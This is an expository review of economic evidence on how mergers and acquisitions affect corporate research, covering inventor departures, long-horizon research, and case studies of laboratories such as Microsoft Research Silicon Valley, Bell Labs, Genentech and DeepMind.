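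Kim's explanation is that ordinary recruits choose their employer, while most start-up staff have no say in whether their company is sold or to whom. Some had joined a start-up to avoid working for a large company. Ng and Stuart (2022) also found higher turnover among acquired staff at American technology companies. Ornaghi and Cassi, who summarise both studies, report that the difference was greater for senior, highly educated and well-paid employees.

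These comparisons show that buying a company is a less reliable way to obtain staff than hiring them, but they don't show how many people would have left the start-up if nobody had bought it. If 25% of its staff would have left within a year anyway, a departure rate of 33% would mean that the purchase added 8 points, not the 21-point gap between acquired workers and regular hires. The explanation based on choice also applies less to deals in which an AI company hires researchers directly, since each of them can turn down the offer.

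### How closely to integrate a research team

A buyer that wants to use a target's knowledge must decide how closely to combine the two companies' research. If it leaves the target's laboratory alone, the scientists can keep their methods, colleagues and projects, but the two groups may learn little from each other. If it merges the laboratories, the two groups can work together more easily, but the target's scientists may lose control over their work.

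*Acquiring Firm Inventors' Performance*, a study of 334 drug company purchases from 1990 to 2007, reviews earlier research on how acquisitions affect inventors. Paruchuri and colleagues (2006) linked the uncertainty of being acquired to a weaker sense of autonomy among inventors, which reduced their motivation. Other researchers found that scientists who remained felt less safe taking risks and identified less with their new employer. Kapoor and Lim (2007) found a lasting fall in the productivity of acquired semiconductor inventors.

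The 334 purchases also reduced the output of the buyers' own inventors, on average. Possible reasons include slower project decisions and managers busy with the integration. Among those who kept patenting, output fell less for inventors with broad expertise when the target worked on unfamiliar technology, and less for specialists when the two companies' technologies were similar. Ornaghi and Cassi leave out buyers' inventors because large drug companies buy others so often that nearly all of their inventors would count as affected.

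In Ornaghi and Cassi's data, 57% of the inventors who stayed patented with colleagues from the buyer. After five years, the output of those who did was indistinguishable from that of the inventors they were matched with, while those who stayed but did not collaborate had lost about two patents each. One possible explanation is that joint work gives acquired scientists access to the buyer's resources and a secure place in its plans.

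The result does not prove that buyers should make scientists work together. The collaborators had patented more before the deal, and matching can't remove every advantage they had. Inventors who file many patents after a deal also have more chances to share one with someone from the buyer, so high output may lead to recorded collaboration as well as the reverse. Nor does the result show that independence is harmful, because someone with no joint patents may work in a protected laboratory or in one that the buyer is slowly closing.

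Verginer and colleagues find that inventors were less likely to leave if they had worked in the same technical fields as the buyer. They also conclude that shared fields help inventors remain productive, but their estimates support this less clearly. Inventors with the most fields in common had the highest output both before and after the deal, but among inventors who stayed, their output fell more than that of colleagues with no fields in common. A buyer may therefore find such scientists easier to keep but still need less of their work. This would fit the finding that merging drug companies' patents fell most in fields where both companies had been active.

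*The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024) links departures from acquired start-ups to loss of autonomy, forced integration or relocation, and the departure of founders. A buyer can decide whether to move a team or combine it with another, but has less control over whether a founder leaves.

### Lost to the buyer or lost altogether

Inventors who leave a merged company for another employer still produce some patents, so research as a whole loses less than the company does. In Ornaghi and Cassi's figures, an inventor who moves would have been expected to produce about 3.7 patents in five years but produces 1.5 for the new employer. The merged company therefore loses 3.7 patents, while the total falls by 2.2.

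Research on displaced workers in general also suggests that some knowledge is useful only with particular colleagues or equipment. Arnold and colleagues (2023), whom Ornaghi and Cassi cite, estimate that workers displaced after acquisitions earned about 4% less because they moved to employers that suited them less well.

According to Kim, many former employees of acquired start-ups found new companies, some of which compete directly with the buyer. A founder who spends years building a product before filing a patent, or who never files one, would appear in patent data as an exit. The estimated exits therefore include an unknown number of people who were still doing research.

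Leaving can also be better for an inventor's output than staying. Verginer and colleagues studied inventors who had patented almost entirely for the target, and so probably knew its methods best. These inventors were less likely than others to leave, but those who stayed had a larger fall in output than similar inventors who left.

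## Is long-horizon research cut more than other research?

Economists have hardly tested whether mergers do more harm to long-horizon research, meaning research whose results, if any, will be usable only after many years. Inventors tend to patent less after someone buys their company, but patent counts do not show whether the lost work would have produced usable results in two years or twenty. A proper test would sort a company's projects before the deal by how long they are expected to take and then follow each group, but companies do not publish such lists.

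Studies of mergers use proxies for long-horizon research, mainly the novelty of a merged company's patents and the number of scientific papers its staff publish. Economists have also studied more generally why companies avoid slow projects, but that work does not cover mergers, so applying it to them is an inference.

### Novelty after a merger

Seru asked whether conglomerates are bad places for novel research. A researcher with a new idea knows much more about its prospects than anyone at head office. If head office moves money freely between divisions, the researcher has a reason to exaggerate those prospects to keep funding. Senior managers know this, so they may avoid novel projects and fund safer ones instead.

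His comparison of completed and abandoned deals fits this argument. After diversifying mergers, the novelty of the targets' patents, measured by average citations, fell by about 60% relative to that of targets in abandoned deals. The targets also produced fewer innovations. The fall in novelty was larger where the buyer already actively moved money between its divisions.

Inventors left at a similar rate in both groups, so the loss came mainly from people who stayed. The impact of the average inventor's work fell by more than half. The similar departure rates suggest that some of the inventors who left drug companies after a purchase would have left anyway.

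About 40% of the fall in novelty came from cases where the buyer later entered an alliance or joint venture. Even if all of that work had moved to partners, novelty would still have fallen by about 36%. The two groups did not differ in market value or accounting performance, which Seru reads as a sign that buyers made up for the lost research in other ways. Alternatively, the novel research may have been worth little to the companies in the years he studied.

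Novelty is only a rough guide to how long-term a research project is. A clever improvement to a popular product can be cited quickly, while research on a distant problem may go uncited for a decade.

*Measuring the effect of M&A on patenting quantity and quality* (Valentini, 2012) comes slightly closer to measuring long-horizon research. It found that the patents of merged makers of medical devices and photographic equipment scored lower on impact, originality and generality, which is the extent to which an invention applies across fields. Generality matters most here because a company that studies a basic question usually can't predict which field will use the answer.

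An increase in minor patents may not explain the whole decline in quality. *Mergers & Acquisitions and technological performance* (Valentini, 2005), a preliminary version, described the effect on patent numbers as "non-significant or positive" but already found lower quality. The decline in quality is therefore a firmer result than the effect on patent numbers.

### Mergers that produced more ambitious work

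Koh and colleagues agree with Seru that targets become less innovative, but they find that research productivity rises at the acquirers and the combined companies. In their data, conglomerates produce more innovation than single-business companies while spending less on R&D, especially where their divisions use related technology. Productivity can also rise when a company drops slow projects, because a project that has no patents yet adds to spending but not to output.

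Results from the industry Valentini studied contrast with Seru's. In *M&A and the Profile of Inventive Activity*, Valentini and Di Guardo (2012) found that the quality of inventions improved more when the merging companies had different downstream resources, meaning what a company uses to make and sell its products. Differences in scientific knowledge had no clear direct effect, though they helped when the two companies served similar markets. Both results may be right, because two device makers with different sales networks still have much more in common than a conglomerate has with a target in an unrelated business.

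How the buyer organises the work may matter too. Li and Wang's *Inter-Firm Inventor Collaboration and Path-Breaking Innovation* tracked inventors from 1976 to 2019 and found that teams with members from both companies were associated with more path-breaking patents than teams from only one. Managers may give their most promising problems to joint teams, which could explain part of the difference.

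The largest reported gain comes from the American merger wave at the turn of the twentieth century. Creanza found that patenting rose about fourfold at companies that consolidated, relative to companies in the same broad technological area that didn't. Breakthrough patents, those both highly novel and highly influential, rose sixfold. Corporate research laboratories were new then, so a merged company that opened its first could easily multiply a small number of patents. That is harder for a modern company that already has a laboratory.

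Most of this evidence concerns the quality of research, but *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, by Bena, Erel and colleagues, examines its direction. It compares the wording of patents by the same lead inventors before and after their companies were acquired. Relative to a benchmark group, the patents became 28.9% to 46.8% more specific to the work of the buyer's inventors. Such specialisation may be the reason for the deal and may produce useful technology, but it leaves less room for questions that do not yet matter to the buyer.

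### Papers fell while patents held up

The most direct evidence comes from scientific publishing. Papers capture early-stage research that patents miss, so an acquisition that reduces papers but not patents has probably done more harm to research further from a product.

*The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, makes this comparison for the three years before and after each purchase. An acquired company may disappear, so they also counted papers published under the buyer's name if one of the authors had earlier published for the target. About 90% of the papers still carried the target's name.

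Publishing did not fall after purchases made between 1985 and 1996. After purchases made between 1997 and 2004, it fell by about a third of the sample average, and by more when Arora and colleagues weighted papers by citations. Patenting rose after the earlier purchases and did not change after the later ones.

These figures support the idea that recent buyers cut long-horizon research more than other research, but they have several weaknesses. The fall of 0.20 papers a year was about a third of the average, so the average target published only about 0.6 papers a year. The estimate also compares each target with its own past, at a time when established publishers were reducing their papers by about 25% a decade. The periods before and after a deal are about four years apart on average, so that trend could account for a fall of roughly 10%, or nearly a third of the drop.

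The count also leaves out scientists who moved to another employer, so a drop in it reflects both departures and less publishing by those who stayed. Some buyers may have let the research continue but stopped the scientists from publishing it.

### What buyers stopped paying for

Prices make it easier to rule out a change in publication policy, because a buyer that valued the target's science but meant to keep the results secret would still pay for it. Arora and colleagues examined 26,884 purchases by listed American companies and estimated how the price varied with the target's stock of papers and patents, after allowing for its assets.

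In the earlier half of the period, the elasticity of price with respect to papers was 0.17, so a target with twice as many papers sold for about 12% more. In the later half it was −0.04, close to zero. The value buyers placed on patents did not fall. Only 836 of the targets had published any papers, so the result depends on about 3% of the deals.

If this is right, founders who hope to sell their start-ups have a reason to do research that leads to patents, and little reason to do research that leads only to papers.

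The fall in price was part of a wider decline in corporate science. Arora and colleagues linked 452,297 scientific articles from 1980 to 2006 to listed American companies that did R&D and held patents. Companies that published in the early 1980s averaged about 19 papers a year then and about 14 ten years later. The decline was largely in highly cited papers and papers in leading journals, while the number in the least influential journals barely changed. Meanwhile, patenting grew. Between 1992 and 2006, IBM's papers fell from 1,212 a year to 602, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

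Companies might have done less science because it became more expensive or because it became less valuable to them. Arora and colleagues use stock-market values to tell which. If new research had become more expensive, a company's existing research should have gained value, just as old houses do when building costs rise, but it lost value. Among companies with an established record of publishing research, each paper was associated with about $900,000 of market value in the first decade and $295,000 by the end of the second. These are correlations across companies over time, so they don't show what a particular paper was worth.

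Science did not become less useful to industry. Companies that published research cited scientific papers in their patents more often than before, and the average age of the cited papers stayed at about ten years. But companies did less science themselves, partly because they could get inventions from universities and start-ups.

An earlier version of the study, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), associates the decline with globalisation and with companies concentrating on fewer businesses. In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson argued that a company with many businesses gains most from research with unpredictable results, because one of them can probably use whatever it discovers. Seru found that diversifying mergers reduced novelty, although Nelson's reasoning implies that they should encourage long-horizon research. Having many businesses may give a company more uses for a discovery but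 also create a head office that is reluctant to pay for the research.

Where the research takes place may help reconcile the two. Arora, Belenzon and Rios (2011), in *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, found that centralised research was more scientific and broader in scope, and was more common in companies that relied less on acquisitions. Companies that grow by buying others may leave research with the separate businesses, which have more immediate needs. But Seru found that conglomerates with more novel research tended to give their divisions control of R&D budgets. A company can have a central laboratory without central control of R&D budgets, and vice versa. Both findings are correlations, so neither shows that reorganising a company would change its research.

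### Why a long wait lowers a project's value

A company that can earn 8% a year elsewhere should value a payment of 108 next year at 100 today. It should divide a later payment by 1.08 once for each year until the payment arrives. The value of a project with a distant payoff is therefore much more sensitive to the return its owner demands than the value of one that pays off soon.

In the invented example below, two projects each cost 45 at the start and are certain to succeed. One pays 60 after two years, and the other pays 150 after twelve.

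| | Value today at 8% | Value today at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 60 after 2 years | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| Pays 150 after 12 years | 59.6 | 38.5 |

At an 8% discount rate, the distant project is the better one. At 12%, its value falls by 35% and no longer covers the cost, while the quick project loses only 7% and still goes ahead. An owner who demands a higher return would stop the distant project even though the science had not changed.

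The risk of cancellation works in the same way. Suppose the owner demands a return of 8% a year, and each year there is a 4% chance that a reorganisation ends the work. The quick project has a 92% chance of lasting its two years, and the distant one has a 61% chance of lasting its twelve. The combined effect is the same as demanding 12.5% a year with no risk of cancellation. A company that often buys and reorganises others could therefore discourage slow research even if it has no debt and no bias against such research.

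### Cancer drugs with long trials

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, measured how companies respond to long waits for results. They used cancer trials because the likely delay can be predicted before a trial begins. A company usually has to show that its drug extends patients' lives, which takes many more years when patients already survive for a long time.

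Two prostate cancer trials show the difference. A private company sponsored a three-year trial of a treatment for advanced cancer, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for early-stage cancer.

Budish and colleagues compared the number of clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 across types and stages of cancer. Those with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread widely, about 6,000 enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, and fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

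Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers get fewer trials because scientists have fewer good ideas for treating them. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators accept measures such as blood cell counts as evidence that a drug works, so companies do not have to wait for survival data. In these diseases, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. From the comparison with other cancers, they estimate that each extra year of delay reduces research by between 7% and 23%. If that effect compounds, a five-year delay would reduce research by between 30% and 73%.

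Anyone would prefer a cure sooner, so some reduction in slower research is reasonable. Publicly funded trials show how large it might be without a profit motive. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the survival rate, public trials fell by 8.6% and private ones by an additional 4.4%, so companies reacted to delay about 50% more strongly than public funders did. Only about half of the trials in the data named a sponsor, and Budish and colleagues suspect that private sponsors were less likely to be recorded. The missing names would distort the comparison only if how often they were missing varied with survival time.

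The extra reaction could arise because companies are too impatient or because the patent system leaves less protection after long trials. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file before trials begin, so a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves only two. Essentially all trials longer than 20 years with a known sponsor had public funding. Budish and colleagues cannot say which mechanism matters more. The patent explanation applies only weakly to research that companies don't patent.

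This evidence shows that companies were already reluctant to pay for slow research, so a new owner may inherit little of it to cut. It does not show that mergers make companies more reluctant.

### Shareholders, debt and financial distress

If companies cut long-horizon research because they are impatient, the impatience may come from their investors. Arora and colleagues mention estimates that only about 10% of institutional investors both care about long-term performance and know a company's long-term value. They also suggest that frequent mergers may increase the pressure for quick results, but they describe the evidence on investor pressure as hardly conclusive.

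Budish and colleagues cite research by Bernstein showing that companies listed on the stock market pursue lower-quality R&D than privately held ones, though Bernstein had no direct measure of how long projects take to reach the market. But Arora and colleagues found that publishing fell at about the same rate in listed and unlisted European companies between 1997 and 2007, so a stock-market listing can't be the main reason for that decline.

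Debt may push managers to stop projects that would have been profitable in the long run, though its effect is harder to assess. Following her study of takeovers, Hall reported that R&D intensity fell after companies took on much more debt. But companies often borrow heavily when their growth prospects are poor, and they would then have less reason to do research even without the debt.

Private equity buyouts should be a demanding test, because the fund buys the company largely with borrowed money. Lerner, Sorensen and Strömberg (2011) used patents to measure long-run innovation and found no fall after such deals. But funds may avoid companies that depend on expensive research, as the private buyers in Hall's takeover study mostly did. The result is therefore less reassuring for a laboratory that loses money for years than for the companies that funds choose to buy.

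In a credit crisis, a large owner can be an advantage. Matvos and Seru, in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, found that American conglomerates moved resources between industries when financial markets were under stress, partly making up for the failure of outside markets to do so. A start-up has no other division to turn to. But head office can also take money from a laboratory to support a struggling business, and a laboratory with no sales can contribute little in return.

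There is better evidence that merging itself affects ambitious research than that debt does, at least when the buyer is in a different business. Debt or distress should hurt novelty after any kind of merger, yet Seru found the loss only after diversifying ones, and the acquired companies performed no differently financially from targets whose mergers were abandoned. Diversifying buyers could have borrowed more than others, which would weaken this argument. Debt alone is also hard to reconcile with the evidence on publishing. Publication did not fall after purchases between 1985 and 1996, a period that includes the end of the 1980s takeover boom. It fell only after later deals, when buyers had stopped paying for scientific work.

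Debt may still determine when a cut happens and how deep it goes. But a buyer with plenty of cash can also end long-horizon research, either because its managers can't judge the work or because they no longer want to do science in-house.

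## Why did some corporate laboratories close and others survive?

Microsoft had plenty of cash when it closed its research laboratory in Silicon Valley in September 2014, 13 years after founding it. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, saw the same pattern there as in the decline of Bell Labs and of Digital Equipment's laboratories. Those laboratories had changed owners, but Microsoft had owned the Silicon Valley laboratory from the start. Some of the laboratories that closed after a merger might therefore have closed without one.

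### What the Microsoft laboratory did

Roy Levin co-founded the laboratory in August 2001 and led it until it closed, according to Microsoft's *Roy Levin*. He had previously directed the Systems Research Center in Palo Alto, which belonged to the computer maker Digital and then to Compaq, which bought Digital in 1998. Some of the new laboratory's first staff also came from there. Microsoft chose the area for its talent.

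The laboratory specialised in distributed computing, in which many machines share one task. Its Dryad system made it easier to write programs that process large amounts of data across many computers. Bailis (2014), in *MSR Silicon Valley Systems Projects I Have Loved*, finds ideas from Dryad in almost every later system of this kind.

Theorists at Microsoft Research Silicon Valley helped to invent differential privacy. In a comment on *Farewell Microsoft-Research Silicon Valley Lab* (Reingold, 2014), a former intern recalls that he and Cynthia Dwork, a researcher at the lab, began in 2002 by asking what it means for a database to keep personal information confidential. The existing definitions failed under scrutiny, and so did their own first attempts. Under the definition that emerged a few years later, a method of answering questions about a database is differentially private if adding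 or removing one person's record changes the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so the answers reveal very little about whether any one person is in the data. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the results of the 2020 census.

The laboratory also did work that Microsoft could sell. Levin, in *Microsoft Research Silicon Valley*, lists contributions to the Bing search engine, route-finding in Bing Maps, spam filters in Hotmail and security in Windows Vista. As director, Levin had reason to make the list long, but other people made larger claims. Sergey Yekhanin and colleagues had devised codes that let Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rebuild lost data by reading only a few of the surviving disks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had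 heard that this work alone justified the laboratory's cost (Aaronson, in *Microsoft SVC*), and a commenter on Reingold's post put the saving at half a billion dollars. Neither gives a calculation, but the claim is at least plausible. Assuming 75 people at $500,000 each a year, the laboratory would have cost about $490 million over 13 years, close to the claimed saving.

### Closed in a day

Researchers at Microsoft Research Silicon Valley learned on 18 September 2014 that their laboratory would close the next day, as CRA's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley and MSR’s Letter* recounts. The laboratory was one of 12 that Microsoft ran around the world.

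Accounts differ on how many people worked there. Levin's profile gives about 65 researchers, Bailis gives 75, and CRN's *Microsoft Lays Off 2,100 More Employees* gives "more than 75", citing the laboratory's website. Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014) gives 50, including 15 theorists, based on a staff list that commenters called out of date because it omitted some current staff and included some who had left. eWeek's *Microsoft Lays Off 2,100, Closes Research Lab* (2014) reports 75 researchers but only 50 affected jobs. Both figures could be right if Microsoft moved some people to other posts.

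The closure was part of the largest round of job cuts in Microsoft's history. In July, Nadella (2014), in *Starting to Evolve Our Organization and Culture*, announced up to 18,000 cuts. About 12,500 were in the phone business that Microsoft had bought from Nokia in April, a figure also reported in Nakashima (2014), *Microsoft CEO pivots sharply with 18,000 job cut*. The other 5,500 or so were in the rest of the company.

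Microsoft Research does not seem to have done worse than the rest of the company. Microsoft had about 127,000 employees in July, roughly 25,000 of them from Nokia, and about 5% of the other 102,000 lost their jobs. Microsoft Research still had more than 1,000 people after the closure. If the Silicon Valley laboratory was its only loss, it lost between 5% and 7% of its staff, unusually all at one site.

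The Nokia purchase can explain the closure only indirectly, because the laboratory had nothing to do with phones. The two main reasons Nadella gave for the cuts were to simplify how people worked and to integrate Nokia. Harry Shum, the executive in charge of research, wrote that every part of Microsoft had to share in the cuts (Shum, in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community*). A purchase can lead to a company-wide target for cuts that affects an unrelated laboratory. But Nadella had become chief executive only that February, and he might have reorganised Microsoft in any case. Microsoft described the closure as a consolidation of its west coast laboratories, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Responds To Academic Research Community With An Open Letter*.

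Microsoft did not close the laboratory for lack of money. Two days before the announcement, it had raised its quarterly dividend by 11%, to 31 cents a share. With about 8.2 billion shares, the extra three cents a quarter cost roughly $1 billion a year, more than 25 times what the laboratory cost under the assumption above.

### The argument over the closure

On 14 October, 28 computer scientists sent the heads of Microsoft Research an open letter, which many others later signed. IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab* reports that their main complaint was the timing. Universities hire once a year, so researchers who lost their jobs in September might have no academic post until the following September. The scientists asked Microsoft to help pay for temporary university places and to explain what it now wanted from research. They also warned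 that "we can no longer recommend it as highly to our students."

Shum replied a week later that Microsoft's commitment to fundamental research was as strong as ever. He promised to help the people affected, without saying how, and did not explain why Microsoft had chosen this laboratory.

Matt Welsh, a former Harvard professor who had moved to Google, thought the letter was out of touch. He pointed out that about 75 people out of more than 1,000 had lost their jobs, that Silicon Valley companies were already recruiting them, and that universities could change their hiring calendar. He also argued that companies do plenty of research inside their product teams. A reader replied that joining such a team would mean giving up a line of research after years of work on it. Welsh agreed that anyone who wanted to continue academic-style research would probably have to go to a university.

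Some readers of Computational Complexity's *MSR SVC Letters* (2014) thought autumn was the best time for the layoffs, because applications for the next academic year were about to open. On that view, the complaint was about how long severance pay lasted. Others answered that Microsoft had drawn people from secure university posts by behaving like a university, so it owed them the notice a university would give.

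Welsh was probably right that the researchers would find work, but his critics had the better argument about the research itself, since even he agreed that few other companies would pay for it.

### Where the researchers went

Berkeley and Stanford quickly offered help, and Aaronson expected his group at MIT to do the same. In the days after the closure, he also heard secondhand that Microsoft had offered other jobs to perhaps 10% of the staff, including Dwork, Yekhanin and the laboratory's Turing Award winners. According to USENIX, one researcher, Dahlia Malkhi, co-founded VMware Research that year, so the closure helped another company start a laboratory.

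Google gained the most visible group of researchers from the Silicon Valley laboratory. Martín Abadi, Michael Isard, Derek Murray and Yuan Yu, whom Bailis names among its leading systems researchers, helped build TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. At Google, Abadi also worked with three of the laboratory's theorists, Ilya Mironov, Kunal Talwar and Li Zhang, on a way of training neural networks with differential privacy. Much of the laboratory's knowledge therefore stayed in use, but at a competitor. These researchers were among the laboratory's best known, so their careers are weak evidence of what happened to its junior staff.

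Vardi was more worried about the researchers who stayed at Microsoft. He argued that by closing one laboratory instead of making small cuts in all of them, the company had shown researchers at the others that theirs could be next. Aaronson knew of people in Microsoft's other laboratories who were already looking for jobs.

### Laboratories that shrank after a merger

Digital Equipment opened the Systems Research Center in 1984 with a group of scientists who had left Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. The center survived Digital's near-collapse. Digital had more than 140,000 employees in 1987, and its last chief executive, Robert Palmer, laid off more than 60,000 people between 1993 and 1998 before selling the company to Compaq. The center's work reached products, including AltaVista, a leading early search engine. Mike Burrows, one of the center's researchers, wrote AltaVista's indexing software,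 but Compaq sold most of AltaVista in 1999.

Compaq kept the center open, though Levin and others left for Microsoft in 2001. When Hewlett-Packard (HP) bought Compaq in 2002, it merged the center into its own laboratories nearby. HP later cut its research projects from 150 to 30. Its laboratories once had about 500 researchers and had just over 200 in 2018. That comparison exaggerates the fall, because HP split into two companies in 2015 and each kept some of the research.

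**RCA Laboratories.** RCA's laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey, did much of the early work on colour television and liquid crystal displays. General Electric (GE) bought RCA in 1986, mainly for the television network NBC. GE was very profitable and already had a large laboratory in New York State. In 1987 it gave the Princeton laboratory to SRI International, a non-profit research institute, along with about $250 million of research contracts over five years. That year it also agreed to sell the business that made RCA televisions to the French company Thomson.

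The laboratory was closely tied to a product that its new owner did not want. It continued as a contract research organisation and helped to develop digital television. It could be counted as either closed or surviving, because the staff still had a laboratory but no longer had an owner that would pay for whatever they thought worth studying.

**Bell Labs.** Bell Labs, where scientists invented the transistor, belonged to AT&T, which had a regulated monopoly on most American telephone service. The lab's first big change came from a break-up rather than a merger. In 1984 AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies, which had helped pay for the research and had bought their equipment from AT&T.

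ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) reports that Bell Labs obtained about 100 fewer patents a year after the Bell System was broken up. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that the number of top inventions from Bell's successor companies did not fall. Total American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19%, and companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase. The industry as a whole therefore innovated more after the loss of a monopoly's research budget, at least as measured by patents.

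In 1996 AT&T put most of Bell Labs into a new equipment company, Lucent, which lost most of its workforce after the telecommunications crash of 2001. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in late 2006. The merged company lost about €3.5 billion in 2007, and in August 2008 it stopped basic research in physics and materials. The merger terms had protected Bell Labs' secret work for the US government by putting it under separate American directors, but they did not protect basic science. Nokia took control in 2016 and kept Bell Labs as its research arm, with an emphasis on communications.

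Glaxo bought Wellcome in 1995 and announced the same year that it would close Wellcome's research centre at Beckenham, near London. Glaxo was highly profitable, but its best-selling ulcer drug, Zantac, was about to lose American patent protection, and the company had just opened its own large research centre at Stevenage. The Beckenham centre was still productive. Its scientists had developed lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug that American regulators approved shortly before the takeover and that became one of the merged company's biggest products.

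### Genentech and DeepMind

Roche, the Swiss drug company, bought 60% of the American biotechnology company Genentech in 1990 for $2.1 billion. Nearly $500 million of this went to Genentech itself. The other shares remained on the stock market, and Genentech kept its own management and research programme. In the late 1990s it launched two major cancer drugs, Rituxan and Herceptin.

Roche bought the remaining shares in Genentech in 2009 for about $47 billion and left the company's early research as a separate unit. The American laboratories Roche closed were its own, including its large site at Nutley, New Jersey, whose closure it announced in 2012. Genentech did reorganise some of its research in 2024, 34 years after Roche first took control, when it merged its cancer immunology department into another group.

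DeepMind, a London AI company, had no product comparable to a successful drug to justify its cost. Google bought it in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million and with an agreement to set up an ethics board and keep its technology out of military use. DeepMind made large losses for years, including £477 million in 2019, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, also waived a debt of £1.1 billion. It reported its first profit for 2020, but its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the profit depended on prices agreed inside the group. Some of its research helped Google, for example by reducing the energy needed to cool data centres. Its best-known results, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, earned little directly.

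DeepMind had less independence than this record suggests. Its leaders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more control, but the talks failed in 2021. Google also took over DeepMind's health team, and in January 2023 DeepMind closed its office in Edmonton, Canada. Three months later, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain.

### What separates the two groups

| Laboratory | Owner's finances | Tie to products | Terms | Time before the main cut |
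|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research Silicon Valley | Strong | Several contributions | No deal | 13 years after founding |
| Digital's Systems Research Center | Digital and Compaq both under pressure | Some; Compaq sold most of AltaVista | Ordinary purchases | 4 years after the first sale, at the second |
| RCA Laboratories | Strong | Close, but GE sold the business | Gift to SRI with five years of contracts | About a year |
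| Bell Labs (basic physics) | Heavy losses | Weak | Protection for secret government work only | Under 2 years after the Alcatel merger |
| Beckenham | Strong, with a major patent about to expire | Close | Ordinary purchase | Under a year to the announcement |
| Genentech | Strong | Close | Majority stake, other shareholders until 2009 | No comparable cut |
| DeepMind | Strong | Weak at first | Reported limits on use; own management | 9 years to the merger with Google Brain |

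The owner's wealth does not explain well why some laboratories survived and others did not. Genentech and DeepMind had rich owners, but so did RCA Laboratories, Beckenham and the Microsoft laboratory. A rich owner may be necessary for expensive research to last, but these cases suggest that it is not enough. Vardi argues that only a dominant company can afford broad, slow research, and that laboratories decline when their owners lose that dominance. This fits Bell Labs and also IBM, where no merger was involved. After IBM lost almost $3 billion in one quarter of 1992, its research shifted towards near-term work and many scientists left, including Vardi. His explanation does not fit GE, which gave away a laboratory while the company was thriving.

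A laboratory's ties to products are an even poorer guide to whether it survives. Beckenham closed even though it had a valuable new drug, while DeepMind grew despite losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

The buyer's reason for the purchase fits the cases better. Roche and Google bought Genentech and DeepMind mainly for their research. GE wanted a television network, HP wanted Compaq's computer business, and Glaxo wanted Wellcome's medicines and the savings from combining the two companies. In those three deals the buyer also had its own main laboratory, which the acquired one duplicated. Roche had overlapping laboratories too, but it valued Genentech's scientists more than its own American sites. Overlap gives the buyer a reason to close a laboratory, and which one it closes depends on how it values the two groups.

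Deal terms probably helped Genentech. While other shareholders owned 40% of the company, Roche could not treat Genentech's research budget as its own money. But a buyer that values a research team is more willing to promise it independence, so the terms may also have been a sign that Roche already valued Genentech's research. Success also protects a laboratory. Roche might have been less patient if Genentech's cancer drugs had failed, so its apparent good treatment of Genentech may partly be a result of good research.

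### Famous cases are not a sample

People remember Bell Labs because it produced the transistor, and they wrote about the Microsoft laboratory because its alumni were prominent and angry. Ordinary laboratories that closed after a merger, or carried on quietly, leave much less of a record, so the famous cases can exaggerate how much a buyer's motive matters. Suppose companies buy 100 laboratories for their research and 80 survive for ten years, while another 100 change hands in deals made for other reasons and 60 survive. The buyer's motive makes a difference of 20 percentage points. But someone who knows only two famous survivors from the first group and four famous closures from the second would think the motive decides everything.

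Whether a laboratory counts as having survived also depends on when one checks. In 2000, Digital's Systems Research Center would have counted as having survived its takeover.

*The Report of Corporate Research Labs' Death Was an Exaggeration* uses directories of American industrial laboratories, including obscure ones, from 1921 to 1998. The number, size and prevalence of laboratories rose over the century. This is compatible with the decline in corporate science, because companies can run more laboratories that each publish less. The paper also finds that companies with laboratories had 4.7% to 11% lower R&D productivity than companies without them, and suggests that laboratory staff pay too little attention to outside ideas. Companies may also build laboratories to work on harder problems, which would lower their measured productivity even if the laboratories were well run.

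### What closures do to inventors and their cities

Economists have few direct measurements of what happens when a laboratory closes, but they have studied what happens to inventors when their company declines.

In *When they leave declining firms highly skilled high tech workers*, Melissa Haller (2022) used patent data from 1976 to 2015 to follow inventors from 110 American companies that had closed, gone bankrupt, merged or been bought, including Kodak, General Motors and Motorola. In some regions as many as 70% of the inventors patented again, but in others only 20% did. Productive and well-connected inventors found new patenting jobs more easily and were more likely to move to another city to do so. Inventors did better where there were many technology companies in a variety of fields, and had more trouble if their skills were narrow or they could not move.

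The results help explain why Welsh was so relaxed about the Microsoft researchers. They were productive, had strong networks, and lived in the best place in the world to look for such a job. The same closure in a city with one large technology employer could have ended many more research careers. Haller's figures don't isolate the effect of mergers, because she grouped them with bankruptcies and closures and included people who left by choice.

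A closure can also affect inventors who never worked for the company. Moretti (2019), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak was the main high-tech employer until digital photography destroyed its film business. The city's high-tech cluster shrank by 49.2% after 1996. By 2007, the productivity of Rochester inventors outside Kodak and outside photography had fallen by 20.6% relative to inventors elsewhere. These inventors weren't competing with digital cameras, so they most likely became less productive because they had lost nearby colleagues, suppliers and ideas. However, Kodak's collapse hurt the whole city's economy, and closing a single laboratory would probably have a much smaller effect.

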